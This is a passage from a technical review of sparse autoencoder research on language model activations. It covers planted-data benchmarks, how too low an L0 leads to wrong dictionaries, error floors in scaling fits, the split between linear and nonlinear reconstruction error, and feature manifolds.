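| TopK | 84.9% | 87.6% | 0.983 | 0.986 |
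| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 89.4% | 0.981 | 0.988 |
| Matryoshka | 83.7% | 87.3% | 0.982 | 0.985 |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0% | 0.237 | 0.333 |
| ReLU | 0% | 0% | 0.205 | 0.246 |

BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs do as well as TopK here, although they failed in the crowded space. ReLU SAEs reach a cosine of only 0.2, hardly better than chance, since the best match among 16,000 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.15. Measuring encoder directions may slightly understate their performance, because a good encoder direction can differ from the decoder direction to cancel interference. But the data have so little overlap that this is unlikely to explain such a low cosine.

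Feature anchoring, which ties some latents to known directions, moderately improves these results. For BatchTopK, it reduced the share of missed directions from 15.2% to 10.6%. The scores exclude the anchored directions, so the anchors helped the SAEs find others. Some of these misses were therefore avoidable, but the table doesn't include reconstruction errors, so it is unclear whether the error fell too.

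In a further experiment, Tang and colleagues report a much larger benefit for ReLU SAEs, with recovery rising from 0% to 85.5% on 1,000 directions. The 85.5% must come from a threshold much looser than 0.95 or from an error, because the average best cosine in that run was only 0.292. If 85.5% of the directions had exceeded 0.95, the average would have been at least 0.81. The main table also gives 0% recovery for an anchored ReLU SAE. The improvement in average cosine, from 0.254 to 0.292, is a safer guide to the benefit.

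### When the wrong dictionary has the lower error

If L0 is too low, a wrong dictionary has a lower squared error than the correct one. For example, two concepts might have orthogonal directions v₁ and v₂, each with a strength of 1 when present. Out of every 100 tokens, 3 contain only the first concept, 3 only the second, 2 both and 92 neither. The concepts are correlated, since independent concepts this common would appear together on only 1 in 400 tokens. The SAE has two latents, only one of which can be active on each token, and its offset is zero.

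The correct dictionary is v₁ and v₂. A mixed dictionary keeps v₂ but replaces v₁ with (2v₁ + v₂)/√5, which leans towards the second concept by about 27 degrees. It reconstructs the first concept alone as 0.8v₁ + 0.4v₂, and both together as 1.2v₁ + 0.6v₂:

| Token contains | Tokens | Error per token, correct | Error per token, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First concept only | 3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Second concept only | 3 | 0 | 0 |
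| Both | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Total error | | 2 | 1 |

The mixed dictionary halves the error, and training can reach it in small steps. If the first latent leans by a small angle ε (in radians), the total error is about

2 − 4ε + 3ε²

A lean of size ε removes error in proportion to ε and adds error in proportion to ε², so a small enough lean lowers the total error. The correct dictionary is therefore not a local minimum. For independent concepts of the same frequency, the best lean would be only 3 degrees. If two latents could be active, the correct dictionary would have no error, and any lean would increase it.

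*Sparse but Wrong* proves in general that when L0 is below the true value, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the expected squared error. In one experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct dictionary for five concepts, two of them active on average, and set L0 to 1.8. Training moved the SAE away from that dictionary. Its latents took on positive components of concepts that tended to occur with their own and negative components of concepts that tended not to.

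With 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary at the same L0 had an error of 4.88. The SAE achieved this 44% lower error by learning the wrong directions. An SAE trained at an L0 of 11 learned all the true directions, and one trained at an L0 of 18 learned many of them correctly but mixed others.

Training at a low L0 can also cause errors that remain after L0 is raised. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gradually raised L0 from 2 to 11, the SAE still had many wrong directions at the end, but it found the right ones when they lowered L0 from 20 to 11. The first SAE is a clear case of search failure, because the correct dictionary has almost no error at an L0 of 11 and training didn't find it. This also supports starting TopK training with a large k.

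### Lower error and a truer dictionary as separate goals

Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting error against L0 and preferring the lower curve. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that this would lead them to reject a perfect SAE at any L0 below the true one. A better optimizer would not help, because at an L0 of 5 it would find the mixed dictionary more reliably. Reviving dead latents or escaping a local minimum reduces error, but whether the dictionary also gets closer to the true features depends on the SAE having enough latents and a suitable L0.

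Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest estimating it from the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions, which rises when latents share parts of the same concepts. In their planted data, this average is lowest at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B, the L0 selected this way also gives the best results on sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents can identify a labelled concept. They conclude from this measure that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

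Other quality measures aren't yet a reliable replacement for reconstruction error. Chanin built a perfect SAE for SynthSAEBench, with the 4,096 most frequent true directions and their exact strengths. This SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on a standard test of whether an SAE can remove a misleading association from a classifier. Sparse probing tracked true quality reasonably well, but on single concepts nearly every trained SAE had accuracy above 0.99. In a separate comparison on Gemma 2 2B, no other measure distinguished SAEs during training as clearly as squared error.

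### Partly random SAEs on a language model

Korznikov and colleagues asked how much reconstruction depends on learning the right directions in a real model, where nobody knows what those directions are. They trained SAEs with part of the weights fixed at random values and compared them with ordinary ones. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 160:

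| What training could change | Explained variance | Sparse probing accuracy | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Everything, but decoder directions stay within a cosine of 0.8 of their random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Everything except the decoder directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Everything except the encoder directions | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

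The causal editing score measures whether changing latents alters one fact in the model's output without altering others. Trained SAEs reconstruct better than the random baselines. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs on standard measures, including reconstruction, but this is fair only for some of the other scores. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0.148 with full training and 0.430 with random decoder directions, so learning the dictionary removes about two thirds of the error that a random one leaves. Even the SAE with limited movement has 45% more error than the fully trained one.

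That SAE is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions have almost no chance of aligning with a given concept, but they count only a near-exact match as alignment. If r is the random start and v is the direction of a concept at right angles to it, the vector 0.8r + 0.6v satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with the concept. Every latent can therefore learn a substantial part of any direction, and the encoder is unconstrained. The SAEs with fully fixed directions are better evidence that probing and editing scores can be fairly high without a learned dictionary.

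### How closely planted data resemble a language model

A failure on planted data doesn't prove that the same failure causes the error on a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to choose the number of directions, their correlations and their hierarchy without knowing the real values. Their data also contain only straight, one-dimensional directions, whereas some concepts in language models may occupy curved or multidimensional regions. They point out that SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns seen on language models, such as the high error and good latents of Matryoshka SAEs. These matches make the benchmark more credible, but different causes can produce the same pattern.

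Planted data can also be harder than real activations in some respects. In the 100-dimensional space of Korznikov and colleagues, random directions come much closer to each other than even billions of random directions would in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's near-perfect recovery is specific to their planted setup. On Gemma, partly random TopK SAEs came about as close to their fully trained versions as partly random SAEs of other designs did to theirs.

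## What error is left after the repairs, and are the activations to blame?

TopK SAEs have no penalty that could shrink their activations, and AuxK keeps nearly all of their latents alive. Yet the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to such SAEs in 2024 still has an error floor. For GPT-4 at k = 32, the floor is a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.199. If the formula held for every width, no dictionary trained this way could get below that floor. Gao and colleagues tentatively suggest that the floor exists because activations mix components with different amounts of structure, from clean sparse directions to pure noise.

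They trained SAEs with k = 32 on pure noise, in the form of random Gaussian vectors with 768 entries. The error fell with dictionary width n as n^(−0.04), compared with about n^(−0.26) for GPT-2 small activations of the same size. At these rates, a dictionary 64 times as wide would cut the error by 66% on the activations but by only 15% on the noise. If activations contain some noise, their error curve will look like a power law plus a constant over any ordinary range of widths, even though no part of the error is constant.

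### What a fitted floor can show

A fitted floor applies to one training method over the widths tested, not to every possible dictionary. Gao and colleagues call their results a bound on what their own training method can achieve, and expect better optimizers and learning-rate schedules could improve it greatly.

Gao and colleagues found pairs of latents in their GPT-2 SAEs that they suspect result from a failure of optimization. The ten most frequently firing latents often include two with almost exactly opposite decoder directions. The one that fires less often has no clear meaning and seems only to cancel false activations of the other. When both fire, they use two of the k latents allowed per token but contribute little to the reconstruction.

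The height of the floor also depends on the formula. The published version of the paper by Gao and colleagues relates the error to training compute C, measured as a fraction of the compute used to train GPT-4:

L = 0.09 + 0.056 C^(−0.084)

This floor is less than half of 0.199. The formula for width would give a floor that low only with more than 300,000 active latents per token, far more than the number of entries in an activation. Both floors are extrapolations. At a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, near the top of the plotted range, the reducible term is still 0.147. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 800 million times GPT-4's training compute.

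A small excess error in the widest SAEs can even make a fit show a floor where none exists. Suppose that each eightfold increase in width multiplies the error of a fully trained SAE by 0.8, so that three such SAEs have FVUs of 0.40, 0.32 and 0.256, which follow a pure power law. If training of the widest SAE stops slightly early, at 0.27, a power law plus a constant fits the three values exactly, with a floor of 0.187. An excess error of 5% in one SAE thus produces a floor about as high as the one for GPT-4. Fitting more widths reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

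### How long wide SAEs need to train

Wide SAEs are the most likely to stop training early, because they need more data. Gao and colleagues found that the training tokens needed grow as n^0.65 on GPT-4 and n^0.6 on GPT-2 small, where n is the number of latents. At the GPT-4 rate, going from 1 million to 16 million latents takes about six times as many tokens. The average latent still gets less training, because it fires on about 38% as many tokens over the whole run. Gao and colleagues point out that this trend must eventually break down, because the number of training tokens per latent would approach zero.

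Gao and colleagues trained their SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens, but it had not converged. Its latents began to match known concepts, such as the language of a text, only after about 10 billion tokens. Including this SAE in the fit could have raised the floor for the reason above, but they left it out. The narrower SAEs had stopped improving before training ended, so early stopping probably explains little of the GPT-4 floor. The floor may still include error that their training recipe cannot remove with any amount of data.

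### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues studied these errors in a paper first released in 2024 and published in April 2025. They used existing JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and 9B and TopK SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, so an L1 penalty could not have caused the errors. They ran the models on 300 texts of 1,024 tokens each and discarded the first 200 tokens of each text, which are easier for SAEs to reconstruct. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of the remaining 247,000 or so activations and tested them on the rest.

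The errors were surprisingly predictable. In most layers, a linear function of the activation predicted 70 to 95% of the variation in the squared length of the error. A linear map predicted 15 to 72% of the variance of the error vector itself. A narrow SAE's squared error on each token, multiplied by a single constant, also predicted a wider SAE's squared error well, so wide SAEs mostly have large errors on the same tokens as narrow ones.

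The linear map splits the error e into two parts:

e = Bx + r

The linear error, Bx, is the part of the error that the map predicts from the activation x, and the nonlinear error, r, is the rest. Least-squares regression makes r uncorrelated with x, so the variances of Bx and r add up to the variance of the error. The total FVU is therefore the sum of a linear and a nonlinear FVU.

In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear FVU stayed about the same as the dictionary grew, provided L0 was fixed. For layer 20 of the 9B model at an L0 near 60, Engels and colleagues put it at 0.122. They fitted the total FVU for a dictionary of width W as

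FVU(W) = 0.186 + 2.708 W^(−0.317)

Subtracting 0.122 gives the linear part:

| Width W | Total FVU | Nonlinear FVU | Linear FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 | 0.122 | 0.189 |
| 131,072 | 0.251 | 0.122 | 0.129 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.219 | 0.122 | 0.097 |
| Infinite | 0.186 | 0.122 | 0.064 |

The split is approximate. Engels and colleagues describe the two parts as about equal for the narrowest SAE, but in the fitted numbers the linear part is about 1.5 times as large as the other.

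The last row is the least certain because it depends on an extrapolation. The curve 0.122 + 0.90 W^(−0.16) almost matches the published fit at 16,384 and 1,048,576 latents and differs from it by at most 3% in between. If that curve is right, the linear error would eventually vanish. Telling the two curves apart requires very uniform SAEs, but the L0 values of these were only near 60, with 62 for one with 131,072 latents and about 68 for one with 16,384. By the GPT-4 formula, that difference in L0 changes the error by 1 to 2%.

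The nonlinear error isn't constant in every layer either. Engels and colleagues found that it fell somewhat as width increased in layers 5 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 9 and 31 of the 9B model, although these layers have fewer SAEs to compare.

### Why some linear error might remain at any width

Adding Bx, a fixed matrix times the activation, to the reconstruction would remove the linear error without activating any more latents. An SAE may be unable to remove this error, because some parts of an activation may be too dense for a sparse code. Suppose that one part varies evenly and independently over 100 dimensions on every token. The six largest of its 100 coordinates hold only about a third of its squared length on average, so an SAE would have to use much of its L0 on this part and would still reconstruct it poorly, however well it was trained. A matrix would reproduce the part exactly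 if no other concepts used those dimensions. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a dense channel with a small number of dimensions to SAEs.

A training fault can produce the same result. Suppose an SAE fails to learn 1,000 ordinary sparse concepts because some of its latents are stuck as near-duplicates of each other. If the missing directions are nearly at right angles to the learned ones, a matrix can extract their contribution from the activation, so the regression again shows linear error. This error would persist as the dictionary grew if training failed in the same way at every width.

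To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change the training while holding width and L0 fixed. That might remove a training fault but would not remove a dense component. Engels and colleagues analysed finished SAEs, so the remaining linear FVU of 0.064 could come from either.

### Where the nonlinear error comes from

The reconstruction is x − e, which equals (I − B)x − r, where I is the identity matrix. The nonlinear error r is therefore also, apart from its sign, what remains after a linear map predicts the SAE's output from its input, so it measures how far the SAE departs from a linear function. Latents that switch on and off can cause this departure even if everything in the activations is linear.

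Engels and colleagues suspect that most of the nonlinear error comes from the SAE itself. They model the total error as the sum of the concepts missing from the dictionary, a dense component of the activations, and "introduced" error, meaning mistakes in the directions and strengths of the concepts the SAE has learned. Widening the dictionary reduces only the error from missing concepts.

They tested this idea on activations whose composition they knew. They took reconstructions from an SAE with about 16,000 latents, which are sums of known directions, and passed them through the SAE again. They hid some latents to imitate missing concepts, added noise to the input to imitate a dense component, and added noise to the output to imitate introduced error. Their estimate of introduced error, which comes from the nonlinear error, correlated with the output noise at 0.90 and with the input noise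 at only 0.14. Their estimate of the dense component correlated with the input noise at 0.98.

If the same holds for real activations, the SAE causes most of the 0.122, or up to about two thirds of the 0.186 floor. But the method worked less well when Engels and colleagues replaced the SAE's directions with 100,000 random ones in 4,000 dimensions. Even without noise, the estimate then changed with the number of hidden directions, when it should have stayed constant. The interpretation therefore depends on how the directions in real activations are arranged.

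Noise in the activations can also cause nonlinear error. Suppose the signal supplies 90% of the variance in every direction, independent noise supplies the other 10%, and an SAE reproduces the signal perfectly and none of the noise. The total FVU is then 0.1. The best linear prediction of the noise is 0.1x, because a matrix cannot separate noise from signal in the same direction. This prediction accounts for an FVU of only 0.01, so the other 0.09 is nonlinear error. By the same calculation, noise that made up 14% of the variance in every direction would explain the entire 0.122 without any fault in the SAE. In the test by Engels and colleagues, noise may have appeared mostly as linear error because it was spread evenly over all directions, including many where the signal is weak and a matrix can separate the two.

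Other tests suggest that the nonlinear error is not just noise, though it seems to contain fewer ordinary concepts than the linear error. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of the error from an SAE with about 16,000 latents. The new SAEs explained about 41% of the variance of the nonlinear error and 46% of the linear error. For comparison, a greedy code over random directions would explain only about a quarter of the variance of evenly spread noise, assuming the new SAEs had about the same width and L0 as the old one. A language model's descriptions of individual latents also predicted where those latents fire about 5 percentage points better for the SAE trained on linear error than for the one trained on nonlinear error.

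The regression for squared length provides another test. If concepts are orthogonal and each has a fixed strength when present, a linear function can predict the squared length of their sum. For example, a concept with strength 3 adds 9 to the squared length, which is also three times the vector's component along that concept's direction. The prediction is almost perfect for the activations themselves but notably worse for the nonlinear error, which suggests that this error is not simply a sum of unlearned concepts.

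Engels and colleagues also added each part of the error back to the reconstruction inside the model. Each part improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, which is evidence against the nonlinear error being noise that the model ignores.

### What a stronger encoder recovers

A better encoder might remove some of this error without any change to the dictionary. Engels and colleagues recomputed the codes for Gemma Scope dictionaries with a greedy search called gradient pursuit, using as many latents on each token as the original encoder had. This cut the total FVU by 3 to 5%, or about 0.01 for the narrowest SAE, but left the nonlinear FVU almost unchanged. They suggest that the search corrected only easy errors, such as leftover shrinkage. So if the SAE introduces most of the nonlinear error, that error probably comes from the dictionary or the limit on L0 rather than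 a poor choice of code.

This small gain is consistent with the proof by O'Neill and colleagues that the encoder limit is above zero. Their theorem covers every sparse code, and an encoder may still do well on the codes that actually occur. They make a similar point about earlier proofs that ReLU autoencoders can converge to the right solution, which cover only particular distributions or starting points close to the solution.

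O'Neill and colleagues also measured the encoder limit on planted data with 16 directions in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active at a time. They trained encoders to predict the true codes directly, so a bad dictionary could not affect the result. Encoders with a hidden layer outperformed the ordinary SAE encoder once they had enough training compute. The planted data has many more active directions per dimension than an SAE on a language model is likely to have, so the result shows that the limit matters but not how much it matters for GPT-4 or Gemma.

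Gradient pursuit had to use directions trained jointly with a one-pass encoder. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) instead trained the dictionary with a greedy encoder from the start. Their MP-SAE uses matching pursuit, the same search as DB-KSVD.

Suppose a dictionary contains v₁, v₂ and v₃. The cosine between v₁ and v₂ is 0.8, and v₃ is at right angles to both. The activation is v₁ + 0.5v₃. If the encoder directions are copies of the decoder directions, the responses are 1, 0.8 and 0.5, so TopK with k = 2 selects v₁ and v₂, and the squared reconstruction error is 0.89. Matching pursuit also selects v₁ first, but it then subtracts v₁ from the activation, which leaves 0.5v₃. The response of v₂ is now zero, so the next step selects v₃ and the error falls to zero. A trained one-pass encoder could avoid this mistake by changing its encoder directions, but that becomes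 harder as the number of directions in the same space grows.

Each step of matching pursuit is linear in what remains of the activation, but what remains depends on the directions already chosen. Costa and colleagues argue that an MP-SAE can therefore find features that no single linear map can read from the activation. No step increases the error, so the user can allow more latents after training without making the reconstruction worse. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that, with unlimited steps, the reconstruction approaches the activation's projection onto the space spanned by the dictionary, so the error approaches zero if the dictionary spans all dimensions. But this guarantee allows any number of active latents, so it doesn't establish the lowest possible error at a fixed L0.

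A stronger encoder can lower the error without improving the dictionary, as the matching pursuit SAEs on SynthSAEBench showed. None of these experiments rules out a much better dictionary, because gradient pursuit keeps directions that gradient descent found for another encoder, and an MP-SAE also learns its directions by gradient descent.

### Features on curved surfaces

A dictionary can also use up its latents on a few common features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, study features that occupy a curved surface, or manifold, instead of a single direction. For example, the days of the week lie on a circle in some language models. An SAE can cover the circle with more and more latents, each firing on a shorter arc. When Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling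 slightly until dozens of latents covered the circle.

They treat training as a decision about how many latents to give each feature, using a model that Brill developed in 2024 for the scaling of neural networks. If feature i is present on a share pᵢ of tokens and receives nᵢ latents, the total loss is

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

An ordinary one-directional feature needs only one latent. If all features were like this, an SAE with N latents would learn the N most common ones. On a manifold, however, the loss may fall gradually as n^(−β). Suppose that such a manifold is present on 10% of tokens and β is 0.05. When it already has 1,000 latents, one more lowers the average loss by

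0.1 × 0.05 × 1,000^(−1.05) ≈ 0.0000035

If leaving out an ordinary feature adds 1 to the loss whenever that feature is present, this gain equals the gain from learning a new feature that appears once in about 280,000 tokens. Training would therefore add the 1,001st latent on the manifold rather than learn any rarer feature.

The effect of enlarging the dictionary depends on how fast feature frequencies decline. Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and that the loss on every feature falls as n^(−β), where n is the number of latents representing it. If α is smaller than β, the number of features learned grows in proportion to the total number of latents, N, and the loss falls as N^(−α). If β is smaller than α, the number of features grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), and the loss falls as N^(−β). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05,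 an SAE with ten times as many latents would learn only five times as many features. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features because a single common manifold took up so many of the latents.

This could easily look like a floor, because with β = 0.05, widening the dictionary 64-fold, the difference between the narrowest and widest SAEs in the table above, would reduce the error on the manifold by only 19%. Most of this error would probably count as nonlinear. For example, if eight evenly spaced latents cover a circle and only one may fire at a time, the FVU is 0.05, and 95% of that is nonlinear error, because the error changes direction from one arc to the next.

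Whether real SAEs waste latents like this depends on the shape of the manifolds. On hollow spheres, where every point has the same length, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for 6 to 8 dimensions, and the highest-dimensional spheres could occupy at least 10,000 latents. But a feature in a language model usually varies in strength as well as direction. When they let the lengths vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, one for each sign, because the SAEs learned a basis for the space instead of covering the sphere's surface. This result held for both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs and is the strongest evidence against the explanation.

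The evidence on α is weaker. Michaud and colleagues sorted the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fire and found that frequency falls with rank to the power −0.57 or −0.74. They conclude that α may be about 0.5 to 0.7. But the power in their formula is −(1 + α), so a value of −0.57 would make α negative, which their model doesn't allow. They also give a more speculative estimate of 0.07 to 0.34, based on exponents from the scaling laws of language models.

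If many latents shared one low-dimensional manifold, their decoder directions would be close together. In some Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, only 10 to 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. Michaud and colleagues examined these latents in one SAE and found that every such neighbour was dead. Many more latents had very close neighbours in the image model Inception-v1, but these could also be plain duplicates, which the L1 penalty does little to discourage. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether manifolds harm SAEs on real models.

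### What each explanation predicts

Several explanations for the remaining error can be true at once, but they predict different changes as width, L0 or training time increases:

| Explanation | Wider dictionary | Higher L0 | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved features that absorb latents | Slow fall; neighbouring directions move closer together | Fast fall once enough latents can fire to form a basis | No change |
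| Features that no linear map can read | Slow fall at best | Slow fall | No change |
| Dense component in a limited subspace | Almost constant linear error | Slow fall | No change |
| Noise | Almost no change | Slow fall | No change |
| L0 below the true number of active concepts | Slow fall, as latents learn combinations of concepts | Steady fall until L0 reaches the true number | No change |
| Training stopped early | Fall levels off in the widest SAEs | No clear prediction | Fall, largest in the widest SAEs |

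These predictions assume that the SAE otherwise trains well. A poor local solution could persist under all three changes, and only a different training method would reveal it.

The best evidence for features that no linear map can read comes from small networks. Costa and colleagues cite recurrent networks that learned to copy sequences and stored them in "onion-like" representations of this kind. The nonlinear error in Gemma 2 is consistent with such features but doesn't identify any.

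The nonlinear error hardly changes over a 64-fold increase in width, which is evidence against explanations in which more latents would quickly reduce it. For example, the error can't come mainly from simple curves such as a circle, where going from 8 to 16 latents, with one active, would cut the FVU from 0.05 to 0.013. Noise, a low L0 and manifolds with many dimensions all remain possible explanations.

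Increasing L0 reduces the nonlinear error in the experiments by Engels and colleagues, but nearly every explanation in the table predicts this. How fast the error falls is more informative. In the GPT-4 formula, doubling k lowers the floor by only 6%, and halving the floor would take about 3,500 times as many active latents. If the floor existed only because k was slightly too low, it should fall much faster. However, the formula holds only for small k, so it could miss a sharp fall at higher values.

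Some tokens also seem to need more latents than others. Gao and colleagues found that tokens later in a text are harder to reconstruct, and suggest that activations there contain more features. TopK uses the same number of latents, k, on every token, so a k that is high enough near the start of a text may be too low later. But the texts Gao and colleagues used were only 64 tokens long, while Engels and colleagues measured errors only after the first 200 tokens.

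Training time is the hardest factor to assess for Gemma 2. Engels and colleagues used already trained SAEs that differed in width and L0, but they had no series that differed only in the amount of training. They therefore couldn't check whether more data would have improved the widest SAEs. A few percent of avoidable error in those SAEs would substantially change the fitted floor.
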